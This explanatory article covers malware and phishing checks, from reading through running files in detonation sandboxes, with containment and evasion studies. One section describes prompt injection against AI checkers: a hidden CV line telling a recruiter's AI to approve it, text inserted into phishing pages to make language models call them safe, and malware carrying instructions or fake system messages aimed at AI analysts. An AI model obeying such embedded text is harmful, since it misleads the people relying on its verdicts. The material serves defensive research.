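# When Verifying Safety Requires Giving an AI System More Dangerous Capabilities

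## Why reading alone cannot settle whether something is dangerous

A checker is a program or AI system, such as a mail filter, antivirus program or AI assistant, that judges whether a file, link, web page or program would do harm. A static check only reads the item, while an active check fetches it over a network, renders it (draws it as a person would see it) or executes it (runs it as a program). Active checks can reveal more, but they also need more permissions, and each permission gives an attacker more to exploit and lets a simple error do more damage. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities face the same trade-off, because a model's written answer about breaking into a computer is weaker evidence than a real attempt, and an attempt requires giving the model tools.

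Suppose a user asks an AI assistant with access to their mailbox whether an email is safe. The email appears to come from a supplier and has an attached file and a link to an invoice. The assistant could check it at four levels.

| Level | What the assistant does | What it can learn | What it newly exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Reads the message, the sender's details, the link's address and the contents of the file | Whether the address or file matches a known threat, whether the sender's domain fits the supplier, whether the wording or code looks suspicious | The assistant's own judgement, to any text the attacker wrote |
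| Fetch | Requests the link's address | Where the link leads at that moment and what the server returns | The fact that someone is checking, and from which network; the assistant also takes in more of the attacker's material |
| Render | Opens the page in a browser, or the file in a viewer | What the user would see, including anything the page's scripts assemble after loading | Flaws in the browser or viewer, and any account logged in there |
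| Execute | Runs the file | Which files it changes, which programs it starts, which machines it contacts | Everything the running file can reach |

The last two levels overlap, because a browser that displays a modern page also runs the page's scripts, though it restricts what they can do.

The right-hand column describes a growing attack surface. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The bottom row is serious largely because of credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder into a system). If the assistant runs the attachment on the user's own laptop, the file may reach the saved passwords and the mail account. Running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and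 programs the code inside can reach, removes most of that access. According to NIST's *Sandbox* entry, an application in a sandbox usually has no access to the file system or the network. The code can still reach whatever the people who set up the sandbox let through, deliberately or by mistake.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) starts from the premise that every design decision that makes an agent (an AI system that plans and uses tools) more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface. The premise is not a measured result, and it does not specify how much each decision adds. Fetching one web page from a throwaway machine adds far less than running a program on a machine that holds the company's files.

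### No detector can be perfect

If reading could settle the matter, nobody would need the lower rows of the table. One reason to doubt that it can is a proof from the 1980s. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no program can correctly separate all viruses from all other programs, and Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, gave the proof again alongside experiments with working viruses. A virus, by this definition, is a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. The proof goes by contradiction:

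1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always finishes and correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone could then write a program, P, that contains the detector and runs it on P itself.
3. The author builds P to do the opposite of the answer. If the detector returns "virus", P infects nothing. If it returns "not a virus", P infects other programs.
4. Suppose the answer is "virus". P then infects nothing, so it is not a virus, and the detector was wrong.
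5. Suppose the answer is "not a virus". P then infects other programs, so it is a virus, and the detector was wrong again.
6. The detector errs on P whatever it answers, so it was not perfect, and no perfect detector can exist.

David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), reaches the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer it in every case. Evans takes any program, redirects its file changes to a throwaway copy of the file system, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program infects something only if the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist.

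Running the program does not solve this problem. However many steps a checker watches, some program will stop one step later, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer active checks to static ones. Cohen extended the theorem to detection by behaviour, using the example of a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus, yet people use it legitimately every day. Whether a particular run is an attack depends on the input, which the checker must again judge by its appearance.

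The proof establishes that every detector that always answers must be wrong about some program, but not how often. A detector could be right about nearly everything that people actually send each other. Cohen noted that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, even though every scheme can be circumvented by some virus. A detector's designer can also choose which way it errs. At the extreme, as Evans notes, a detector that calls everything a virus never misses one. A mail filter that blocks every attachment it cannot clear is a milder version, and it loses some business mail as a result.

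Strictly, the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle run a program until the machine's whole state repeats, but even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2^131,072 states, so this is impractical. Changing the question is more useful. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) proposes a form of risk assessment that a program can decide for a large class of behaviours. Evans points out that a monitor that blocks forbidden actions as they happen could in theory be perfect, provided that someone can define those actions precisely without also stopping useful programs. This is consistent with Cohen's result on behaviour because the monitor only has to stop the next forbidden action, not classify the program. Sandboxes use the same idea.

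### What is missing from the text

What pushes checkers beyond reading in practice is more mundane. Often the dangerous part is simply not in front of them.

Attackers pack programs by compressing or encrypting the working code and adding a small routine that restores it when the program starts. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware with most of its text strings encrypted. The malware also carried an encrypted copy of Tor, software that hides where network traffic goes, and unpacked it only while running. The key to the strings was in the file, so patient analysts could still decode them.

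SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program for spying on Mac computers that someone uploaded in May 2026 to VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus products. About a month later, the static engines there still did not detect it. By reading the program, the analysts recovered the commands available to the operator, the names of fifteen settings, and a script for stealing browser data and a copy of the Mac's password store. They could not recover the encryption key or the values of the other settings, because the operator supplies them when the program runs, and they found no code that showed exactly when the theft would begin. The program could also download a programming environment for the script at run time. Running the file might have answered some of these questions, but without the operator's settings it might equally have shown very little.

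A link's address determines which server receives the request, but the server can return different pages depending on the visitor's country, device or network. In a practice called cloaking, the operator of a phishing site, which imitates a real site to collect passwords, sends a harmless page to a security company's machines and the false login page to everyone else. Reading the address cannot reveal cloaking, and fetching the page shows only the version meant for that visitor.

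An attacker can also change a web page after it has been checked. If a mail filter examines the invoice link at eight in the morning, the attacker can replace the page at nine, before the user clicks at noon. A page can even change during a single visit. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a scam advertisement whose scripts assembled some of its hidden text after the page had loaded, with a delay so that the first scans would miss it. A tool that read only the page's original source would have missed that text, though it could have found other hidden text that was in the source from the start. The email attachment's contents stay fixed once the message arrives, but anything it downloads later can change as easily as a web page.

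### Reading exposes a language model too

For conventional software, reading a file is close to harmless, apart from flaws in the program that opens it. Cohen gives the example of a system that can only display a file to a user. No virus can infect it because it cannot modify anything. In the same paper, Cohen says that nothing fundamental separates data from programs, since information becomes a program when something interprets it as one. A language model interprets everything it reads, so AI checkers do not have the same protection.

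The resulting weakness is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. Databases once had a similar problem, and engineers solved it by fixing in advance which part of a query counts as an instruction. A language model has no such division. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully remove the problem. Training and careful labelling can make injection harder, but when an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the model can do. Designers should therefore assume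 that an attacker can use any tool the model can. A model that reads mail from strangers, for example, should never hold privileges that one would not give those strangers.

An attacker may be able to manipulate an AI system's verdict even when the system has no tools. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who controls only the wording of an email.

In the paper's threat model, that attacker may want the model to label the email harmless, or to rewrite and polish the fraudulent text.

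In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) measured how well such attacks work on AI phishing checkers. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and confirmed that four models from 2025 recognised all of them as phishing. Then they inserted each of 25 messages at each of eight places in every page, which made 2,000 test pages. The models received the page source, a screenshot and the address, and ran nothing. With a simple prompt, the attack succeeded on 39.9% of pages against OpenAI's GPT-5 and on 84.7% against Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers counted refusals and unusable output as successes, along with wrong verdicts, because any of them breaks an automatic filter. The most effective messages presented the page as education, research or security training.

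Even when the researchers left the page unchanged and put the text only in the link, the simple prompt failed in 20.0% of cases with GPT-5 and 33.5% with xAI's Grok 4 Fast, though never with Google's Gemma 3. Greater ability did not reliably help, because models with better vision were also better at reading faint text that a human visitor would overlook.

Defences helped some models a lot. After Koide and colleagues marked page content as untrusted, supplied the brands' real domains and checked the format of the output, GPT-5's failure rate fell to 0.3%. On real phishing sites with inserted text, it fell from 52.0% to 8.9%, which is still high for a mail filter. But Llama 4 Maverick still failed on 61.7% of the imitation pages, and Gemma 3 began to flag a quarter of legitimate sites as phishing. These models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

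There is less evidence that these attacks work outside the laboratory. The malware that Check Point Research examined contained a crude instruction to report that it was clean, but the two OpenAI models the team tried ignored it. The Mac program carried 38 false system messages that imitated an analysis tool's format, apparently to make an AI analyst give up, but SentinelLABS reports no case of this working. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on a single page but knew of no confirmed success against an advertisement checker in actual use. Google saw malicious injection attempts on the web rise 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. However, Google began its search with well-known injection phrases, so it would tend to miss more inventive attacks.

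An assistant that only reads the supplier's email can still be manipulated by it, and may miss what the link and the attachment do. Whoever commissions the check has to decide when fetching, rendering or executing them would reveal enough to justify the added exposure, and how to reduce that exposure without learning less.

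## Deciding whether a check needs to act

Running a suspect file catches some malware that reading it misses. In most recent comparisons, running the files catches two or three more per hundred malicious files when the malware resembles what the detector already covers, and nine or more when it does not. Whether that justifies exposing the checker to the file depends on how much harm a compromised checker would cause and how much can be settled first by checks that use fewer resources.

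### What running a file adds

Early experiments suggested that static analysis, which reads a program's code without running it, was a weak way to detect malware. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) took three worms that four commercial virus scanners all recognised. They rewrote the code so that it still worked, but a static tool could no longer tell which addresses the program jumped to or where it kept its data. Two scanners then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. A research detector that looked for a program copying itself, rather than for fixed bytes, also missed all three. Moser and colleagues concluded that static detection should be combined with dynamic analysis, which watches a program as it runs, because most such disguises stop working once the code executes. A test on three worms shows that evasion is possible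 but doesn't measure how common it is.

Machine learning later gave static checks a way around the problem. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled programs can pick up statistical traces of malware without working out what the code does. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, tested this approach on packed programs, using 392,168 files. Their static classifier made fairly few errors as long as the training data included harmless packed programs, because packers leave parts of the original file recognisable. It did much worse on unfamiliar packers. When the researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 44%, 47% and 83% of the harmless files packed with the missing packer in three of the tests. When they encrypted whole programs strongly, it could not tell harmful programs from harmless ones at all.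 *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) repeats the concern that static features often reflect the compiler or the packer rather than the program's behaviour.

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* that running files to detect malware added little to reading them. They used 67,000 malicious files from 670 families (groups of related malware) and 16,611 harmless ones, and ran each file in a sandbox to record what it did. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed malware and false alarms, was 0.957 for reading alone, 0.926 for running alone and 0.948 for the two together.

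The experiment favoured reading because the sandbox records were often incomplete and most of the malware was familiar, with over 93% of it already detected by at least 20 antivirus engines. The combined detector still caught 99.1% of the malware, against 96.7% for reading alone. Its F1 score was lower because that measure also counts mistakes on harmless files. On families absent from the training data, reading caught 81.5%, running 89.8% and the combination 90.8%. Dambra and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two to decide whether a file is malicious, despite the lower F1 score.

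Static classifiers also go out of date quickly. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) trained one on a single month of Windows files from 2019 and tested it on the following year's files. The paper also used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to write detection rules from sandbox reports. The classifier alone caught 93.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.10% of harmless files. Combining it with the rules and the model's own reading of the reports raised the catch rate to 96.4% and cut false alarms to 0.03%. The classifier's performance fell most late in the year, as new malware families appeared and old ones changed. Retraining it every month on newly labelled files raised its catch rate to 95.8%, 0.6 points below the combination. A team that keeps its static detector current therefore has less to gain from running files in a sandbox.

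Most of the malware that the behavioural rules missed had near-empty sandbox reports, because it either detected the sandbox and did nothing or crashed. These files are old, but in a smaller test on malware from 2026, a new set of rules still caught 93.9%.

A poor imitation of the victim's computer can make detection worse. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) used an emulator, software that imitates Windows, instead of a full sandbox. The emulator stage was less accurate than the static classifier, so the system caught less malware when it sent more files to the emulator.

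Commercial products gain a good deal from the last step. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) evaluated 20 consumer products on 10,000 malicious files. Scans with access to the vendors' online services detected 96.8% on average. After the testers ran the remaining files, average protection rose to 99.79%, reducing the average number of misses from 320 to 21. But these files ran on the protected computer, and a product passed if it blocked the malware or undid its changes. A mail filter must classify a file before delivery, so it may not gain as much.

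### Cheaper steps to try first

Running every file is slow. In the system that Ponte and colleagues built, extracting features for the static classifier took about 0.26 seconds per file, and emulation took about 8.1 seconds. A full sandbox can take five minutes or more, according to Saul and colleagues. Systems therefore usually apply the faster checks first and run only the files still in doubt. In the faster versions of the Ponte system, matching known patterns resolved about 13% of files and the static classifier resolved about 80%, leaving roughly 7% to run.

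The easiest step is to look up the file's fingerprint, or hash, a short number computed from its contents. A match with a list of known malware or known good software shows almost immediately whether the file is safe. But any change to the file produces a new fingerprint, so a repacked copy of old malware will not match. Querying an outside service discloses the fingerprint but not the contents. This is harmless for a common file, but if the file was written to attack a single company, the query reveals to the service that someone there has received it.

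The next check is the sender's and link's reputation, which includes how long the sender's domain has existed, whether it has sent malware before, and what others report about the linked site. This check can fail when attackers use trusted services. Microsoft describes campaigns that deliver harmful files through SharePoint, OneDrive and Dropbox, which most companies cannot easily block. Attackers can also misuse a publisher's digital signature. In another campaign Microsoft investigated, the malicious programs carried a valid Extended Validation certificate, which issuers grant only after additional identity checks. The certificate identified the signer but didn't establish what the programs would do. Checking reputation online also discloses whom the company corresponds with and which links it receives, and some links contain a secret key that opens a shared document.

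Malware signatures, which are unrelated to digital signatures, are patterns of bytes that analysts have found in known malware. One pattern can match many variants, but signatures miss malware that shares no pattern with earlier samples. A scanner that stores its patterns locally discloses nothing about the user's files, but an attacker may be able to extract the patterns from the scanner. Ponte and colleagues measured how much knowing the patterns helps an attacker by disguising 700 malicious files. In the version of their system that ran the most files, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did.

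An existing report from someone else's sandbox can provide evidence of a file's behaviour without running the file again. Saul and colleagues found usable reports on VirusTotal for 87% of the malicious files in their dataset but only 53% of the harmless ones. An invoice that a supplier wrote for one customer will rarely have a report. For Android, *AndroTruth* (2025) found structured reports for 48% of 8,172 samples. Only 5.4% of those reports recorded outbound network traffic, probably because the sandbox had limited connectivity. A report that shows no harmful activity may therefore mean only that the malware could not reach its operator.

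Requesting a new report means uploading the file, which can expose confidential information. Pandagle (2025) reported for TechNadu that in April 2025 Microsoft's Defender wrongly flagged links to documents on Adobe's cloud service. Users checked these harmless links by sending them to ANY.RUN, an online sandbox, which made over 1,700 corporate documents public. BornCity, a technology blog, explains that ANY.RUN published what users of its free plan uploaded. Dark Reading's *Tech Insight* had warned in about 2008 that banks and government agencies might be unable to use public scanners because of the risk of disclosure.

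Leaving most files unrun can make a detector easier to fool. When Ponte and colleagues let the static classifier clear files too readily, an attacker only had to fool that classifier, because the emulator never ran the files it cleared. The version that ran nearly every apparently harmless file resisted attack best, but took at least four seconds per file on average. Intermediate settings kept most of the speed and much of the resistance.

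### A worked calculation

In an example with made-up figures, a company receives 10,000 attachments a day, 10 of them malicious. Reading the attachments misses 2 of the malicious ones, and running them misses 0.5 on average. Each malicious file the checker runs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of compromising the checker.

1. Running prevents 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 missed files a day.
2. Running all ten malicious files causes 10 × 1/10,000 = 0.001 compromises a day, or one in about three years.
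3. Running pays as long as 0.001 compromises cost less than 1.5 missed files. The limit is 1.5 ÷ 0.001, so a compromise may cost up to 1,500 times as much as a missed file.

If the checker runs only the files that were not flagged during reading, it runs two malicious files instead of ten, and the limit rises to 7,500. This is a second reason to try the easier steps first, but it is weaker than it looks because malware good enough to go undetected during reading may also be more likely to break out of a sandbox.

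Whether a checker should run suspicious files can depend on the credentials it holds. Suppose the checker is a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it, and a compromise does as much harm as ten missed files. Running all ten malicious files then causes an expected loss equivalent to 0.01 missed files a day and prevents 1.5. If the checker instead holds a token that opens all 5,000 of the company's mailboxes, and losing it does as much harm as 5,000 missed files, the expected loss rises to 5 missed files a day, over three times the gain. The token may also raise the chance of a compromise, because malware that can read it inside the sandbox doesn't have to break out. If that chance were 1 in 100, running the files would be worthwhile only if a compromise did less harm than 15 missed files, down from 1,500. Removing the token reduces both the harm from a compromise and any added chance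 of one, usually without making detection worse.

The assumed gain of 1.5 files in ten is generous. The table below uses miss rates from published tests instead. It still assumes the 1 in 10,000 chance and that all ten malicious files are run.

| Miss rates taken from | Missed by reading, out of 10 | Missed with running added, out of 10 | Running pays if a compromise costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
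| The illustration | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1,500 missed files |
| Dambra and colleagues, new families | 1.85 | 0.92 | 930 missed files |
| AV-Comparatives, average product | 0.32 | 0.02 | 300 missed files |
| Saul and colleagues, classifier trained once | 0.64 | 0.36 | 280 missed files |
| Dambra and colleagues, familiar families | 0.33 | 0.09 | 240 missed files |
| Saul and colleagues, classifier retrained monthly | 0.42 | 0.36 | 60 missed files |

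False alarms can matter as much as compromises, because 9,990 of the 10,000 attachments are harmless. If running the attachments adds 100 false alarms a day, and each does a hundredth of the harm of a missed malicious file, they cancel out 1 of the 1.5 extra malicious files caught, and the limit in the illustration falls to 500. When Saul and colleagues let the language model judge sandbox reports on its own, it flagged 8.8% of harmless files. That rate would produce almost 880 false alarms a day here, compared with about three for their combined system.

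The weakest input is the chance that a malicious file compromises the checker, which none of these detection studies measured. Estimating the harm from a compromise means guessing what an intruder would do next. Even the number of malicious attachments is uncertain, because a company can count only those that someone eventually detects.

Research on detectors has paid little attention to how to decide whether a check needs to act. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) argues that recent systems do not account for the cost and delay of each kind of evidence. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) finds that earlier work has not adequately addressed when to accept a verdict, escalate it or hold the file for an analyst.

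A company can still work out how wrong its guess would have to be to change the decision. For the disposable machine in the illustration, running becomes a mistake only if the chance of a compromise exceeds 1 in 67, about 150 times the assumed 1 in 10,000. For the machine with the mailbox token, running is already a mistake at the assumed chance.

### When to run a file and when to refuse it

An active check is justified when these conditions hold together:

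- The cheaper steps have left real doubt, and the result would change what happens to the file.
- Someone needs the file, and a safer version of it will not do.
- The run is likely to reveal something, because the sandbox resembles the intended victim's computer and the file does not need a password or settings that the checker lacks.
- The file can reach no valuable credentials or data while it runs, and staff can wipe the machine afterwards.
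- The recipient can wait for the result.

If nobody expected or needs the file, blocking it does almost no harm and running it has little benefit, unless a security team is investigating an attack. Refusing to run a file is also better when the checker cannot work without powerful credentials. A confidential document should stay in quarantine if the only sandbox is public. A program like the Mac malware described earlier should also stay in quarantine, because an uneventful run without its operator's settings would be weak evidence that it is safe.

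Quarantining a file keeps the decision reversible and gives antivirus companies time to recognise new malware, though even a month may not be enough, as with that Mac program. For the supplier's invoice, a phone call may be more useful than waiting or running the file. The company can ring a number it already has on record, ask whether the supplier sent the message, and request the payment details in plain text. The call will not show whether the supplier's computer is infected, but once the company has the details, nobody needs to open the attachment.

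## Running suspect files in a detonation sandbox

If the phone call is inconclusive and the company still needs the supplier's attachment, it can detonate the file, which means running it in a sandbox to watch what it does. Carsten Willems, Thorsten Holz and Felix Freiling described an early automated system of this kind, CWSandbox, in 2007. It ran a Windows program, logged the program's requests to the operating system, and reported the network connections the program opened and the information it sent. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, credit CWSandbox with the original design of the malware sandbox, although an emulator-based system later known as Anubis had appeared in 2006.

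### From clean machine to verdict

A detonation today usually goes through seven steps:

1. The sandbox restores a clean machine from a saved copy, so that nothing left over from the previous file affects the result.
2. It copies in the suspect file and opens it. A malicious document may attack only one version of the program that displays it, so some sandboxes keep several versions.
3. A script imitates a user by moving the mouse, clicking and typing. The machine also holds made-up documents, browsing history and saved passwords, because some malware does nothing on a computer that looks unused.
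4. Monitoring software records system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program), changes to files and settings, and network traffic.
5. The sandbox stops the run after a set time, usually a few minutes, or earlier if the program crashes.
6. Software or a human analyst compares the record with known malicious behaviour and writes a verdict.
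7. The sandbox wipes the machine by restoring the saved copy again.

The preparation in the second and third steps can determine whether a sample shows malicious behavior at all. *SoK*, a structured review of 84 papers on malware sandboxes by Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues, includes an experiment on this. Each of 1,471 recent samples from eight malware families ran for up to two minutes in each of two sandboxes. One had 18 ordinary programs installed, 280 fake documents and a script that imitated a user. The other had little more than its default settings. On average, the prepared sandbox drew out malicious network activity 4.5 times as often and characteristic file activity 1.6 times as often. With Agent Tesla, one of the most common families at the time, 47.5% of samples showed malicious network activity in the prepared sandbox and none did in the other.

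The comparison probably overstates the effect of preparation because it used two different products. The prepared sandbox was VMRay, a commercial service that monitors from outside the machine, and the other was Cuckoo, a free program. The comparison still shows that a default installation can miss nearly everything from a common malware family. Alrawi and colleagues therefore advise testing a new sandbox on malware whose behaviour is already known.

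Even in the prepared sandbox, only 28% of the samples of one family, Blacknet, produced malicious network activity. Most of the rest crashed because software they needed was missing or they did not work on Windows 10. They might have run on a victim's older computer.

Küchler and colleagues estimated that malware typically executes between 10% and 40% of its code in a sandbox. If a file does nothing malicious during a run, the verdict should therefore not be "safe" but a description of what was tested, such as "No malicious behaviour in two minutes on this version of Windows".

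CWSandbox ran its monitoring software inside the same copy of Windows as the malware, where it could record in detail which program did what. But malware may notice the monitoring software or tamper with its records. Many newer systems monitor from outside that copy of Windows, which is harder for malware to notice. But an outside monitor records memory and processor activity, and has to work out which file or program each event belongs to. Network traffic is easier to record from outside.

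### Emulators, virtual machines and real computers

| The file runs on | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emulator | Software imitates the processor and other hardware | It can record every instruction | It is slow, and malware may notice errors in the imitation |
| A virtual machine | A program called a hypervisor divides one real computer into several separate ones | It is fast, quick to reset, and many fit on one server | Malware may notice signs of the hypervisor, and a flaw in it could let malware out |
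| Bare hardware | The file has an ordinary computer to itself | There is no imitation to notice | It is harder to monitor and slow to wipe |

Some emulators imitate Windows as well as the hardware. Kruegel (2014), in *Full System Emulation*, explains why this works poorly. Windows offers programs tens of thousands of functions, so an emulator typically covers only the popular ones, and malware can call a rare one to check whether that function works correctly. Running a real copy of Windows on emulated hardware avoids this problem but takes more computing power. The emulator that Küchler and colleagues used slowed programs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7.

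Few researchers use bare hardware against evasive malware, even though it seems the obvious choice, partly because wiping the machine takes time. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a "farm" for running malware that the team had operated for six years, using all three kinds of machine. Reinstalling Windows on a physical computer took about six minutes, so a computer that ran each file for two minutes would spend three quarters of its time being wiped.

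That may still be acceptable for one company. The company in the earlier illustration received 10,000 attachments a day. If the quicker checks leave 7% of them in doubt, as in the faster versions of the system that Ponte and colleagues built, 700 files need eight minutes each. Four computers would be barely enough. A security firm that runs 200,000 files a day in the sandbox would need more than 1,100.

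Alrawi and colleagues found no evidence in the research they reviewed that one kind of machine was better than another for detecting malware. They recommend emulators or virtual machines for most purposes because these are easier to adapt and to run in large numbers. A company that chooses them also assumes, as Kreibich and colleagues do explicitly, that the malware cannot break out of the virtual machine.

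### How much network to allow

Outbound access, a sandbox's permission to send traffic to other machines, is the hardest setting to choose. Much malware does little until it reaches its operator's server, where it collects instructions or further programs. Kreibich and colleagues expect that malware in full isolation will "almost surely fail to operate as intended". Isolation may still be enough for someone who only needs a verdict, because an invoice that tries to contact an unknown server as soon as it opens can be identified as malicious from that attempt alone. But if the file's only job is to download a more harmful program, an isolated sandbox will never show what that program is.

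Unrestricted internet access lets the malware work properly, including against other people. An infected machine may send spam, help overwhelm a website, click on advertisements to defraud the advertiser, or relay someone else's attack. The victims pay to clean up infections and filter the spam, and the sandbox's operator may face complaints or legal trouble. Other networks may start blocking the sandbox's address, which distorts later results. The CWSandbox paper acknowledged that using the system "might cause some harm to other machines".

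Giving malware open internet access also discloses information to the attacker. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012), a review of research methods with some experiments, reports that just over a third of the malware families that used the network sent out details of the sandbox in readable form. These details included its internet address, Windows user name and exact version of Windows. An operator who collects them can learn to recognise the sandbox next time.

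Researchers were often careless about containment, or at least did not report how they handled it. Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware, and in three quarters of them the researchers had let it reach the internet. Of the 28 papers for which containment was relevant, 71% did not describe the researchers' precautions, and two stated that there were none. Some of the teams that did not describe precautions may still have taken them.

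The sandbox can simulate the internet by sending all traffic to local servers that imitate real ones. This prevents harm to anyone outside, but the imitation has to be good. Waledac, a family of spam-sending malware, stopped working in GQ when a local mail server did not give the same greeting as Google's. Some other families made plenty of connections but sent no messages, because the local server strictly enforced the official rules for email and the malware broke them in small ways. A simulation also cannot supply the operator's current instructions to infected machines, which may be what an analyst most wants.

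**Filtered real access.** GQ's operators let some traffic out and kept the rest in. They worked out the rules for each kind of malware as follows:

1. They refused all contact with the outside and diverted everything to a "sink", a local server that accepts any traffic without giving a meaningful reply.
2. They examined what the malware was trying to do and separated requests for instructions from attacks.
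3. They allowed only the requests for instructions, defined as narrowly as possible. They might permit web requests with one particular form of address, for example, but not web traffic in general, because malware can also attack websites that way.
4. They ran the malware again and repeated the process until it could receive instructions while its attacks stayed inside.

The result is an allowlist, which permits only the listed destinations or actions. A separate server applied the rules to each connection. It could allow, slow, drop or redirect the connection, or rewrite its contents.

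Very little traffic has to leave the laboratory under such rules. One of GQ's activity reports covers a machine infected with Grum, another spam-sending family. GQ let 682 connections through to the operator's server and diverted 144,997 mail connections to a local one, so less than half a percent of these connections left the laboratory. The malware still attempted to deliver over 93,000 messages, none of which got out.

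Refusing by default also caught unexpected behaviour. In 2008 the team was studying Storm, a network of infected computers, some of which relayed messages for the operators. Published articles often said that these relays did nothing malicious themselves. The sink then began to receive attempts to log in to other people's websites and plant malicious code in their pages. Those attacks would have gone ahead if the team had relied on the articles and written looser rules.

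The filter was not perfect, however. In 2009 GQ's addresses appeared on a list of spam sources, although the team had let out only one harmless test message to Google's mail service. Google recognised Waledac from its greeting and reported the sender, so the team stopped allowing even test messages.

Kreibich and colleagues say they can guarantee that malware in GQ will not harm others, as long as its attacks can be distinguished from its requests for instructions. That is a strong claim, given that they also admit GQ had no way to verify automatically that a set of rules worked as intended. The Botlab team, which ran a similar project, was more pessimistic and stopped analysing new malware because even a harmless-looking message to an operator's network might cause other infected computers to send harmful traffic.

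Rossow and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the GQ paper, also recommend internet access with containment, but their experiments used looser rules than GQ's. They diverted spam and attempted infections, limited bandwidth and the number of connections, and watched for breaches. They let ordinary web requests through, so an attack made of such requests could have passed.

Even with real network access, only 39.7% of the 10,670 samples that Rossow and colleagues ran showed any network activity. Some samples had lost their servers, and in 15% of the runs of the Sality family, the malware contacted an address that defenders had already taken over. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that what malware does depends on outside servers the analyst does not control, so a second run of the same file may go differently. An analyst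 who may need to defend a verdict later should keep the recorded traffic.

GQ relies on rules written by hand for each kind of malware, which isn't feasible for a mail filter that receives thousands of unfamiliar files a day. For most of these files, it makes more sense to block outside contact, simulate a few basic services and treat attempted connections as evidence. An analyst can then allow filtered outside contact for the few files whose behaviour is still unclear and important enough to justify the work.

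### How often malware hides

Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran 183,340 Windows programs, including some harmless ones for comparison. Their tool recognised 53 known techniques for hindering analysis and defeated each one as it appeared, so that the program would keep running and reveal any others. More than 40% of the malware from 2020 used at least one of them, up from about 30% in 2016.

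A company cannot use these percentages to work out how much malware its own sandbox will miss. Many of the techniques target debuggers, which human analysts use to step through a program, and a sandbox can defeat others once its designers know about them. Four of the techniques were also common in legitimate software. But the tool could not count undocumented techniques.

Maffia and colleagues found that malware had become less likely to check for a virtual machine, which helps the defender. The checks have probably declined because so many companies now run their real servers on virtual machines, and malware that doesn't run there misses valuable victims.

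The failure rate also varies widely between malware families. In Alrawi and colleagues' prepared sandbox, 94% of Lokibot samples produced malicious network activity, compared with 26.5% of Formbook samples. The researchers attributed most of Formbook's failures to its defences against analysis. The same review mentions a study of 1.6 million samples in which up to 62% showed no activity, but that figure includes crashes, missing software and other causes of failure as well as evasion.

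Some malware reveals part of its behaviour only on particular computers. Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni (2025), in *PFUZZER*, looked for this hidden behaviour by running each sample many times and varying what it could learn about the machine. They selected 1,078 samples that were sensitive to their surroundings from 315,231 collected between 2018 and 2023. In 36% of the selected samples, the new method revealed significant activity that the best competing tool had missed. Because of how the samples were selected, this figure is not an estimate for malware in general. When the method found new activity, an ordinary run had more often than not already shown other malicious behaviour. That run would have been enough to decide whether to block the file, but someone cleaning up an infected computer would want to know the rest.

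### How long to watch

The CWSandbox paper reported that running a file for two minutes gave the most accurate results, but Küchler and colleagues note that it described no experiments to support this. Later researchers chose anything from 30 seconds to an hour, usually without giving a reason. To learn what companies do, Küchler and colleagues submitted a harmless program that reported back every ten seconds while it ran. Over the following month it ran in 32 sandboxes. In 23 of them it ran once, for between 30 seconds and four minutes. The other nine never ran it for more than about three minutes at a time.

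They then ran 100,000 samples for up to 15 minutes each. Most finished within two minutes or were still running after ten. Of all the code the samples executed, 98% had appeared in the first two minutes. After that, most of the long-running samples repeated themselves, for example by infecting one file after another.

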